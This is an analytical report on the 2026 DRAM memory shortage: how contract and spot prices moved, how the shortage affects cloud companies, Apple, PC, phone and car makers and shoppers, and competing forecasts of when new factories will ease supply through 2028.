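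Price increases slowed partly because PC and phone makers had difficulty absorbing higher costs, as 심 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망*. Long-term agreements, which covered nearly half of the volume, also limited increases through price ceilings. If prices under all of those agreements had reached their ceilings, prices for the remaining volume would have had to rise by 20–30% to produce the forecast average. PC memory prices were not rising that fast, so some of the agreements had probably not reached their ceilings.

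On November 18, TrendForce forecast DRAM price increases of 5–10% for the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% for the second and 0–5% for each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). This was more cautious than its November 6 forecast that price increases would gain momentum in the first quarter.

These small percentages could easily mislead a buyer budgeting for 2027. Most of the 2026 increase came in the first half, so the average price for the year was well below the year-end price. At the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges, the average conventional price in 2027 would be about 45% higher than in 2026. It would be 27% higher even if prices stopped rising on January 1. An analyst's forecast of a 40% rise in Samsung's and SK hynix's average DRAM prices, reported by 이데일리 on November 20, is therefore compatible with prices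 having almost stopped rising.

### Spot prices fall from a higher level

The spot price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip averaged $43.54 on November 23, according to 财联社. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that it had fallen to $42.71 four days later. The 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was also getting cheaper and cost $60.33, according to the same article.

The DDR4 contract and spot prices are for the same type of chip. DRAMeXchange labels the contract product "1Gx8", meaning about a billion storage locations of eight bits each. 东方财富网's *机构：DDR5 16Gb (2Gx8) 4800/5600现货均价较上日持平* (2026) gives the spot product the same label and adds its speed. The price difference must therefore come from who is buying and when they agree on the price.

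| Product | Price | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 laptop module, 8 gigabytes, contract, end of September | $133 | $16.60 |
| DDR5 chip, 16 gigabits, contract, October | $52 | $26.00 |
| DDR5 chip, 16 gigabits, spot, November 27 | $60.33 | $30.20 |
| DDR4 chip, 8 gigabits, contract, October | $27.50 | $27.50 |
| DDR4 chip, 8 gigabits, spot, November 27 | $42.71 | $42.70 |

The spot price was 55% above the October contract price for DDR4 and 16% above it for DDR5. Spot buyers pay this premium because they have no allocation or have used it up. The premium was larger for DDR4, probably because many DDR4 buyers could not switch to another product.

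Spot and contract prices can move in opposite directions because contract prices adjust late. When spot prices rose steeply, contract prices followed in monthly or quarterly steps and never caught up, so they can keep rising toward the spot price even while it falls. In mid-November, spot sellers were cutting prices to clear their stocks, and buyers were holding off in case prices fell further, according to *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (서, 2026). DDR4 was the weakest product. Much of what trades on the spot market ends up in PCs and other consumer devices, which were selling badly, whereas cloud companies buy nearly all their memory directly from the makers.

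A falling spot price can still be an early sign that contract prices will fall. Flash storage spot prices fell by about 20% in the autumn, and then in November the contract price of a common flash chip dropped 8% to $28.20, its first fall in 23 months (东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026)). The comparison with DDR4 is imperfect, because that flash chip is an old type and customers were switching to alternatives. DDR4's spot price would also have to drop by more than a third just to reach the October contract price. If it kept falling as fast as it did between November 23 and 27, and contract prices rose 3% a month, the two would meet in about three and a half months.

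### What Counterpoint's 369% measures

DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint. TechRadar's headline, *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, is easy to misread as a 369% rise in prices, but the article gives the figure as revenue.

Revenue is price multiplied by volume, so the average price can be worked out from the other two. An increase of 369% means that revenue was 4.69 times its earlier level. If shipments, measured in bits, grew by 4% over the same year, then:

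4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.5

The average price would have risen to 4.5 times its level a year earlier, from about $0.42 per gigabit to $1.90.

However, the 4% may be growth from the previous quarter rather than from a year earlier, since Counterpoint analyst Jeongku Choi said only that shipments rose by that much "in the quarter". The quarterly reading fits other evidence better. TrendForce found that revenue grew 24.5% from the second quarter to the third. If bit shipments grew 4% over the same period, prices rose about 20%, close to the 13–18% that TrendForce had forecast for conventional memory. Micron had also expected the industry's shipments to grow by about 20% over 2026. If they grew that much in the year to the third quarter, the average price rose to 3.9 times its earlier level instead of 4.5 times.

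As another check, compounding TrendForce's quarterly figures and forecasts from the end of 2025 puts conventional DRAM prices at about 4.4 times their level then. The average increase for all DRAM should be somewhat smaller because HBM prices changed little during 2026. It is reasonable to summarize this as a quadrupling, or a 300% rise.

### Cloud companies

Large North American cloud companies were in the best position. Their long-term agreements guaranteed volume and often capped the price, and they could afford to buy more memory when it became available.

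From the start of the fourth quarter, several Chinese cloud companies cut their planned 2027 purchases of server memory outside long-term agreements, and North American companies quickly took the memory this freed up, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. The Chinese companies were also cutting orders for storage drives because they could not get enough AI processors, had large stocks and were slow to make money from AI.

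Despite the claim that memory for 2027 was sold out, customers were evidently able to drop some orders. That memory went to other cloud companies rather than to makers of laptops or phones, so a buyer of PC memory would hardly have noticed. In the flash market, by contrast, North American companies took only part of the storage drives that Chinese companies no longer wanted, and TrendForce now expects flash prices to fall in 2027.

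Cloud companies may even benefit from the shortage other buyers face. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) reports that Amazon expects more customers to consider its cloud services because buying their own hardware has become expensive. A small business that wanted 512 gigabytes of server memory might have paid $4,200 before the shortage. By September 2026, according to the paper, a third-party seller was asking $23,811, though perhaps nobody paid that. Renting a server avoids this expense, at least at first.

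### Apple

Apple had long preferred short contracts and used each renewal to push the price down. This works well when memory is plentiful, but in 2026 it meant negotiating repeatedly as prices rose. According to 财联社, Apple was the only large technology company that had not signed a long-term DRAM agreement with Samsung.

In November, Apple and Samsung were reportedly finalizing a four-to-five-year agreement, which would depart from this practice. EconoTimes' *Apple, Samsung Electronics Near Multiyear DRAM Supply Deal* (2026) attributes the report to the Korean newspaper Maeil Business, which relied on unnamed industry sources. Apple had reportedly also signed a long-term contract with SK hynix, on terms that favored the supplier.

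Such a deal would protect Apple from running out of memory but not from price increases, since the reports mention a minimum volume but no price ceiling. That may suit Apple, which earns far more from an expensive phone than the memory costs, and so would lose more if it couldn't build the phone than if it overpaid for the memory. In its 2026 annual filing, Apple said supply was already constrained and that it expected the pressure on memory and storage to increase.

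Apple had also started passing on the cost by raising the prices of its MacBooks, iPads and several other products. Burke and colleagues do not list iPhones among them. On his last earnings call as chief executive, Tim Cook compared the rise in memory prices to a "100-year flood".

The order affects other phone makers less than its size suggests, because Samsung already sells memory to Apple and a contract for similar volumes would not remove much supply from the market. However, Apple would have a claim on that supply for years, making it harder for other buyers to secure later.

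### PC and phone makers

PC makers were allocated only about 60–70% of the memory they requested, so they were likely to favor models with higher profit margins, offer fewer versions of each model or reconsider how much memory to install, according to Notebookcheck's *AI demand could leave PC makers fighting over shrinking DRAM supply*.

How much a cut in supply hurts depends on which of these a company chooses. A laptop maker that planned 100,000 machines with 16 gigabytes each needs 1.6 million gigabytes. With an allocation of 65%, it gets 1.04 million and could use it in several ways:

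| Choice | Laptops with 16 GB | Laptops with 8 GB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original design | 65,000 | 0 | 65,000 |
| Halve the memory in some machines | 30,000 | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| Buy the missing memory on the spot market | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

Only the last choice leaves the plan intact, but it is expensive. If the contract price rose from its September level by the 13–18% that TrendForce forecast, the company would pay about $19 per gigabyte, or $307 per laptop. Buying the missing 35% as spot chips at $30 per gigabyte would raise the average to $369 per laptop, before the cost of mounting the chips on modules. The company would pay about 20% more for its memory at a time when customers were already buying fewer laptops.

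TrendForce estimated that notebook shipments fell 14% in the third quarter and would fall another 9% in the fourth, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026). If both figures are changes from the previous quarter, the decline over the six months would total about 22%.

This fall in demand did not lower the price of PC memory, because makers were also cutting supply. TrendForce expected Korean makers to produce over 20% less PC memory in 2027 than in 2026, while producing more server memory. If PC makers also need a fifth less memory, they are no better supplied than before.

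Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued for this shift on a podcast, calling it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sat in personal computers, TechRadar reports. After a backlash, he said that people had taken the remark out of context.

Phone makers faced the same squeeze. The research firm IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall 16.7% in 2026 and that the average phone would cost $581, up 27.6%. On those figures, buyers would spend about 6% more in total for a sixth fewer phones.

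The average phone would cost $126 more than in 2025. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price, 8 gigabytes cost roughly $30 in the third quarter of 2025 and $122 a year later, about $90 more. Memory could therefore account for most of the rise in phone prices, although phone memory may cost more or less than the DRAM average. Part of the rise probably comes from makers dropping their cheapest phones because the memory in them costs too much, which raises the average price even if no other phone changes price.

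Samsung's own phone business had no obvious protection from high memory prices. The company made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter, mostly from memory, while its mobile and network division made an operating loss. Selling memory cheaply to the phone business would have moved profit from one division to another and given up sales to outside customers at much higher prices.

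### Module makers and small firms

Module makers such as Adata and its Taiwanese rival Team Group sell to shops, small PC builders and industrial customers. They depend heavily on the supply left over after larger buyers have taken theirs. In September, Team Group's general manager, Gerry Chen, said that module makers had recently received notices from their suppliers (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*).

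On October 27, industry sources told DIGITIMES that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30–50% for the next two to three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). The figure probably refers to supply available to buyers without long-term agreements. It cannot refer to total production, because Samsung expected its own shipments to rise in the fourth quarter.

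Supply to buyers without contracts can shrink quickly even while factories produce more. For example, if makers ship 100 units and contract customers take 60, 40 are left for everyone else. If output then grows to 110 but contract customers take 85, the remainder falls to 25, 38% less than before.

Smaller buyers also seem to pay more. Four 16-gigabit DDR5 chips, enough for an 8-gigabyte laptop module, cost about $200 at September's contract price, while large PC makers were paying an average of $133 for the finished module. The prices come from different surveys, but a gap this wide suggests that companies buying loose chips get much worse terms. A module maker paying $200 for chips could not compete to supply the large PC makers.

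Module makers with old stock did better. A company that bought DDR4 chips for $20 in May could sell them for more than twice that in November, even after spot prices had started to fall. Peter Shu, chairman of the module maker Transcend, expected prices to level off, with limited room to rise and little chance of a fall. If he was right, these companies had good reason to sell soon, because holding stock would tie up money for almost no gain.

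### Cars, medical equipment and telecoms

In June 2026 an industry coalition urged the Trump administration to take urgent action over the shortage, concerned that the memory going to AI data centers could raise prices for cars, medical equipment and telecommunications (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). An executive at TechInsights told the New York Times that an MRI machine might cost more or might not get made at all.

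The risks differ between these industries because memory makes up very different shares of their costs. For a car whose dashboard computer uses 8 gigabytes of DDR4, the contract cost of that memory would have risen from about $17 in May 2025 to $220 in October 2026, an increase equal to around half a percent of the price of a $40,000 car. For a home router that uses 1 gigabyte, the cost would have risen from $2.10 to $27.50 over the same period, which adds almost a third of the price of an $80 router.

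A carmaker can therefore afford memory if it can find any. Its main risk is a stopped production line, since it cannot deliver a car with a missing computer. Carmakers were among the customers asking Samsung in October for long-term agreements, which would address this risk. The router maker, by contrast, may get chips but be unable to sell the finished product at a profit.

Uko's report leaves open what the government could have done. Washington could press memory makers to reserve some supply for particular industries, but because factories were already full, any memory set aside for carmakers in 2026 would have reduced another customer's allocation.

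### Shoppers

People who build or upgrade their own computers saw the increases directly. In the year to September 2026, average retail prices rose 363% for 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits and 294% for DDR4 kits of the same size, according to price samples that Burke and colleagues collected from shop listings. A fast 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit went from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400. (They write for Gamers Nexus, a hardware review site that is openly angry with the memory makers, but their prices are easy to check.)

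These kits were cheap compared with the chips inside them. A 64-gigabyte kit contains 32 16-gigabit chips, which would have cost about $1,600 at September's contract price. Shops were probably still selling kits made from chips that module makers had bought earlier. Retail prices could therefore rise as the old stock runs out, unless shoppers refuse to pay, as many apparently had by November.

Consumer electronics became more expensive too. Microsoft raised Xbox console prices by $100 or $150 from August 1, depending on storage, and dropped its most expensive 2-terabyte model. Sony raised the PlayStation 5's price twice within a year, Nintendo charged more for the Switch 2, and Amazon raised prices on several speakers, e-readers and streaming devices.

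Xbox said its storage and memory costs had risen by more than 2.5 times and that it expected them to double again by the fall of 2027. TrendForce's November forecasts imply a much smaller increase of about 31% for conventional DRAM over that period. Both could be right if older contracts had kept Xbox's costs at 2.5 times their former level while market prices rose to about four times theirs. Much of the expected doubling would then be Xbox catching up to prices other buyers were already paying. Companies in this position may keep raising their own prices for some time after the memory market has steadied.

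### What a buyer without a contract could do

The simplest option for buyers was to pay more, which worked best for products in which memory is a small part of the cost. For other products, paying more meant lower profits or higher prices, and the fall in phone and PC sales shows that many customers would not accept higher prices.

Device makers saved more by putting less memory in each device. At about $19 per gigabyte, a laptop with 8 gigabytes instead of 16 costs roughly $154 less to make. Many thin laptops have memory soldered in place, so their owners cannot add more later. TrendForce also expected device makers to reduce flash storage in 2027 to avoid raising prices.

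By early December, a number of companies, including some in China, were postponing purchases because they thought prices were too high, according to 이데일리's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The risk of waiting depended on whether they bought on the spot market or by contract. The spot price of DDR4 fell 2% in four days in late November, so a spot buyer with some stock left risked little by waiting. A contract buyer that delayed from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the second quarter of 2027 would pay 8–19% more if TrendForce's forecast was right, and might also lose its allocation.

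Buyers could no longer save money by using older chips. DDR4 cost more per gigabyte than DDR5, and prices for DDR3 and even DDR2 were also rising, 东方财富网 reports. Older memory still made sense for a company whose existing design required it, but a company designing a new product around DDR4 would have paid more for a part that makers were about to discontinue.

That left Chinese suppliers, chiefly CXMT, which had about a tenth of the DRAM market and was growing quickly. CXMT was a realistic option for makers of cheaper phones and PCs, particularly in China. A company selling in the United States had to consider political opposition to Chinese memory there, and every customer would have to test the chips in its own products before shipping them.

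## 2027 to 2030: new factories and the dispute over how long the shortage lasts

How long buyers must manage this way depends mainly on when new factories start delivering chips. In nearly every published forecast, DRAM stays scarce through most of 2027. The dispute is about 2028. The memory makers expect another tight year, while several banks and research firms expect prices to fall.

### From a decision to invest to chips on sale

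A memory factory goes through five steps before it earns revenue. The times below are typical of large projects but vary considerably between sites.

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Contractors put up the shell and connect power, water and gases | 1–2 years |
| Cleanroom | They install the filters and air handling that keep dust off the wafers | about 6 months |
| Equipment | The maker installs and adjusts hundreds of machines | 6–12 months |
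| First wafers | The first wafers pass through every process step | 3–4 months |
| Qualification | Customers test the chips in their own products | 3–6 months, often longer for HBM |

Together the steps take two and a half to just over four years, less any time the company saves by overlapping them. Output then starts small because makers add equipment in stages.

A company that already has a cleanroom can skip the first two steps and have chips on sale in about 12 to 22 months. Few had any to spare in March 2026, when TrendForce named the lack of cleanroom space as the main limit on production. A company without spare space can buy an existing factory. In January TrendForce expected Micron's purchase of a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chip maker PSMC to add to DRAM supply in 2027.

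Samsung now plans to build cleanrooms first and install equipment when demand appears, and SK hynix will open its new cleanrooms in phases, according to The Korea Daily. This lets them respond faster if the shortage continues and stop more cheaply if it ends.

### The main projects

The dates for Samsung's P5 and Yongin factories and for SK hynix's Y1 and Y2 come from Digital Citizen and were current in mid-2026. They are best treated as approximate because the site got the units of its HBM figures wrong.

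| Project | Maker | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Yongin Y1, South Korea | SK hynix | Opens February 2027 |
| First Idaho factory, US | Micron | First wafers mid-2027 |
| P5, first factory, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Samsung | Opens July 2027 |
| Onyang HBM plant, South Korea | Samsung | Production from June 2028 |
| Yongin Y2 | SK hynix | Second half of 2028 |
| New Hiroshima factory, Japan | Micron | Equipment arrives in second half of 2028 |
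| P5, second factory, and Yongin | Samsung | 2029 |
| Cheongju M17, South Korea | SK hynix | Under development, no start date announced |

Chips go on sale some time after a factory opens. If equipment reaches Hiroshima in the second half of 2028, customers will probably get the first chips between mid-2029 and late 2030. The factories that matter for supply in 2028 are Y1, P5 and the one in Idaho.

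*强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026) reports that SK hynix is spending 35.2 trillion won on Y2 and 19.1 trillion on M17, about $40 billion in total. The company has also brought forward the completion of all four Yongin factories from 2045 to 2033. Samsung moved up the Onyang plant by about a year. Micron plans to spend more than $250 billion in the US, but most of that spending won't produce any memory before 2029.

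Money is no longer the obstacle it was after the 2023 slump. TechInsights expected the three makers to generate about $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, around 65% more than in the whole previous decade.

### The makers' case for a tight 2028

On October 29 Samsung said that higher investment in 2027 was unlikely to add much to the number of bits produced in 2028. This is right for new buildings, since one started in early 2027 would deliver in the second half of 2029 at the earliest. It is less certain for equipment, because machines that arrive in an empty cleanroom in January 2027 could produce chips for sale during 2028.

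The statement also leaves out money Samsung has already spent. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 29 trillion won, more than three times that of a year earlier, according to a transcript of the October call. It planned to spend 84.4 trillion won over the full year, up 60%, mostly on chips. Supply in 2028 depends largely on this earlier spending, so it could grow quickly even if Samsung is right about its 2027 investment.

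Newer HBM is a stronger reason to expect slow growth. 권 reports from the call that the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, have larger chips and need more steps to lay down their metal wiring. If a chip is 10% larger, about 9% fewer fit on a wafer. If it also needs 10% more time on the factory's busiest machines, the factory finishes 9% fewer wafers. Together these changes would cut chip output by 17%, even with every production line still open.

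Makers may also give HBM more wafers because it will pay better. EconoTimes reported that TrendForce in November forecast a 2027 HBM4 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, which is $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At September's prices, HBM needed to sell for about $50 per gigabyte to pay as well as laptop memory. At the top of TrendForce's range, HBM would nearly match laptop memory, and makers would have less reason to keep wafers for conventional DRAM.

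The third part of the case is the long-term agreements that makers kept signing, which Han in September linked to the expected worsening of the 2027 imbalance. But these contracts redistribute memory without reducing the total. Digital Citizen reports that C.K. Chang, chief executive of the module maker Apacer, warned that makers might release only 30% as much ordinary DRAM in 2027 as in 2026. The same article includes projections that conventional output will grow, so Chang was probably describing the supply that would reach companies like Apacer.

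Micron is at least as pessimistic as Samsung. Kota Nosaka, president of its Japanese subsidiary, expects AI to strain supply further in 2027 and 2028 and says current deliveries are about half of what customers request, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026).

Makers benefit when customers fear a shortage, but they are also investing their own money based on the forecast. That gives it some weight, though they also invested heavily before earlier gluts. Samsung's evidence for 2028 included the combined views of market research firms, but one of the best known of those firms had publicly forecast falling prices a week before the call.

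### The forecasts of an earlier end

Counterpoint analyst 강경수 told a conference in Seoul on October 22 that DRAM and NAND prices could fall 20–30% in 2028, according to 황 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026]"2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*. New output from SK hynix and Micron would begin in 2027, and Samsung and China's CXMT would add more in 2028.

On November 27, TrendForce forecast that increases in conventional DRAM prices would shrink through 2027, perhaps to nothing in the second half, and that prices would fall in 2028, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). The Japanese technology site すまほん!! describes TrendForce's base and pessimistic cases. In the base case, contract prices for every type of DRAM start to fall in the first quarter of 2028, because supply keeps growing strongly while growth in server shipments slows. In the pessimistic case, server makers cut orders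 and use up their stocks, and conventional DRAM prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027.

TrendForce's reasons for caution concern demand for data centers. The US midterm elections could affect how quickly companies build them. Nvidia might change how it helps finance "neoclouds", the smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI processors. New US rules restrict the supply of advanced chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies.

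| Forecaster | Date | 2027 | 2028 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | October 29 | Demand far above supply | Supply still tight |
| Micron | November | Tighter than 2026 | Tighter than 2026 |
| Sigmaintell | September 15 | Supply gap narrows significantly | Growth in 2028, possible pullback in 2029 |
| Counterpoint | October 22 | Prices stable | Prices fall 20–30% in 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | November 22 | Conventional prices up 32% | Down 19% in 2028 |
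| TrendForce, base case | November 27 | Increases shrink, then may stop | Prices fall from first quarter |
| TrendForce, pessimistic case | November 27 | Prices fall from fourth quarter | Steeper fall |

*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's forecast with the makers' forecasts. The title's phrase "years earlier" overstates the disagreement with Samsung, which has forecast tight supply only through 2028. It fits SK hynix better, since SK hynix described its DRAM as effectively sold out through 2029.

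Prices can also fall while supply is tight. *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* (김, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects DRAM supply to fall short of demand by 5.1% in 2027 and 1.2% in 2028. Micron's figure of 50% is much larger partly because it counts requests, which buyers may inflate. The shortage could last longer than Goldman expects. In August, Goldman estimated that Samsung and SK hynix held two to four weeks of stock, compared with a normal four to five. Rebuilding stocks from three weeks to four and a half would take about 3% of a year's output, more than the forecast shortfall for 2028.

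A fall in 2028 would not bring back the old prices either. A 32% rise in 2027 followed by a 19% fall in 2028 would leave the 2028 average about 7% above that of 2026. On TrendForce's quarterly figures, the 2026 average is about 3.2 times the price in late 2025. If the two firms' figures are combined, conventional DRAM in 2028 would still cost more than three times what it did before the big increases, though the firms may not measure quite the same products.

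These forecasters have been wrong about the end of a boom before. In September 2025, TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to peak late that year and decline from early 2026 as new production arrived, but prices almost doubled in the first quarter.

Even after the November cuts, TrendForce's forecast for the 2027 memory market is more than a fifth higher than it was in May. *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026), which the firm published that month, put the market at just over $1.28 trillion. The November forecasts are $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419 billion for NAND.

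### How much CXMT can add

Goldman expects a milder shortage in 2028, mainly because of Chinese expansion and weaker demand from phones and PCs. 张 reports that Goldman's model has CXMT's bit output growing 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028.

If CXMT makes 10 of every 100 units of memory in 2026, close to its share of revenue, it would make 13.6 units in 2027 and 18 in 2028. If total supply reached 120 units in 2027 and demand then rose by 20%, buyers would want another 24 units. CXMT's additional 4.4 units in 2028 would cover less than a fifth of that increase, which is enough to end a small shortage but not a large one.

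Foreign customers can benefit without buying from CXMT, because when a Chinese phone maker switches to it, Samsung or Micron has more memory to sell to others. This works only for products CXMT can make well. In January TrendForce described the company as moving quickly to more advanced processes and planning high-capacity DDR5 and HBM, using Chinese equipment. Restrictions on imports of advanced machines could slow those plans. Goldman expects CXMT to start with older HBM generations in 2027 and reach 6% of the HBM market in 2028.

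### Whether cloud companies can keep paying

In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that the major cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that DRAM and NAND would take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Applying those shares to spending of 100 in 2025 gives:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
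| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Under the forecast, cloud companies would spend 50% more in 2027 but have about 9% less for buildings, networks and the rest of their processors and servers. That is hard to believe, because extra memory is useless without machines to put it in. The forecast is probably wrong about the price of memory, the amount that cloud companies buy or the size of their budgets.

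Large technology companies have limited room to increase capital spending. 강 said that they were putting over 80% of their operating cash flow into it, up from less than 50% in the past, and that Microsoft had reached 96%. He thought growth in this spending could slow in 2027 and approach zero in 2028.

Those who expect a long shortage can point to spending plans that are still rising. The brokerage KB Securities forecast that investment in AI infrastructure would grow 60% to $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage'*. Companies can also borrow to keep spending once their cash flow runs out.

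Flat budgets would not necessarily cause a glut either. If memory became 19% cheaper, as Goldman expects, the same money would buy 23% more, roughly the forecast growth in supply. 강 similarly called the expected fall a return to normal, with memory that now goes to servers moving back to phones and cars. The danger is a cut in spending. If cloud companies spent 20% less on memory and supply still grew 23%, prices would have to fall about 35% for them to buy their usual share.

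### Spot prices and flash as warnings

DRAM spot prices were falling in November, but a drop in retail prices earlier in 2026 had not spread to contract prices, which held steady at the time and later rose. PC Gamer, citing a TrendForce analysis, reported that retail prices of DDR5 kits fell sharply in the US, Europe and China, partly because of debate over TurboQuant, a Google technique for compressing data that AI models keep in memory.

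The warning sign in flash storage is more serious because it involves contract prices and data center customers. 권 reports that TrendForce expects NAND contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and the decline to spread to all types from the second quarter. Makers were set to raise output by 25–30% while Chinese cloud companies were ordering fewer storage drives.

DRAM is better protected than NAND, because North American buyers made up for the Chinese cuts and HBM uses up wafers in a way that no flash product does. But if NAND prices fall and DRAM prices hold, makers will have reason to convert more flash lines to DRAM, as they did in early 2026, and DRAM supply will grow faster than new factories alone would allow.

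### What the share prices show

Samsung and SK hynix made a record combined operating profit of 190.77 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026. Yet on October 30, the day after Samsung reported its results, Samsung's shares were 39.9% below their 52-week high and SK hynix's were 52.5% below theirs, according to The Korea Daily.

The decline in memory shares had begun months earlier. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in the shares had stalled over fears of oversupply. The decline continued after October, and on November 23 Samsung closed at 177,500 won, its lowest since the end of March, while SK hynix closed at 1,085,000 won, its lowest since mid-April.

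A share price depends on the profits that investors expect over many years. Samsung earned 11,462 won per share in the third quarter. At that rate, it would earn its entire November 23 share price in less than four years. Investors would pay far more if they expected these profits to last, so the price suggests that they expect a steep fall. But the price is little evidence about 2027, because someone who expects a severe memory shortage next year and plentiful supply in 2029 would also pay a low price.

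Goldman estimated that investors in the two companies had already priced in zero growth in cloud companies' capital spending in 2028 and memory prices 40% below Goldman's own forecast. By that estimate, investors were much more pessimistic than TrendForce was in its base case.

They may be wrong, and some may have sold for other reasons, such as doubts about AI companies in general. The percentages are also measured from the highest price in a year, which could have been too high. Analysts did not see the fall coming. In August Goldman called the market's worries overdone and kept its price targets. On November 22 it cut them by 30% for Samsung and 43% for SK hynix, though it still recommended buying both.

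### Would long-term agreements survive a slump?

Past downturns give little reason to trust customers' commitments. By the end of 2024, laptop makers had stocked up early because they feared US tariffs, and they then bought less. TrendForce's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* (2024) forecast that conventional DRAM prices would fall 8–13% in the next quarter. Any agreements Micron had with customers did not keep both price and volume up in the 2023 slump.

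The new contracts are harder to leave. By November Micron had signed 26, up from 16 at the end of July, and customers had made $32 billion in prepayments and other financial commitments, up from $22 billion. These commitments averaged about $1 billion for each of the ten added contracts, compared with nearly $1.4 billion for the earlier ones, so the later customers may be smaller or have better terms. Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron's chief executive, said customers would not lightly break contracts with strict obligations to buy or pay. But 张 reports that some of the contracts have no pricing terms, so they may protect Micron's sales volume better than its revenue.

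Goldman estimated that conventional DRAM prices would have to fall at least 32–54% below its forecast over the next two years before customers gained by breaking their agreements. For 2028, that means a price 45–63% below the 2027 average. Memory prices have fallen that far before. They have risen so much that the contracts could come under strain even with prices at one and a half to more than two times their late-2025 level.

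Even then, customers are more likely to renegotiate than to default openly, and two analysts quoted earlier consider renegotiation inevitable in a downturn. A maker would hesitate to sue a cloud company it hoped to supply for the next decade, and Samsung's yearly extension talks give both sides an easy opportunity to trade a lower price for a longer term. Goldman thinks broken contracts would do limited extra damage to the makers' profits. This is plausible because many contract prices already follow the market down to a floor, so a maker would lose only the protection of that floor.

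The weakest agreements are probably those with customers that depend on outside money. Unlike Microsoft, a neocloud that had lost its financing could not pay for memory it did not need. Micron or Samsung would keep the deposit but have to sell the memory to someone else in a falling market.
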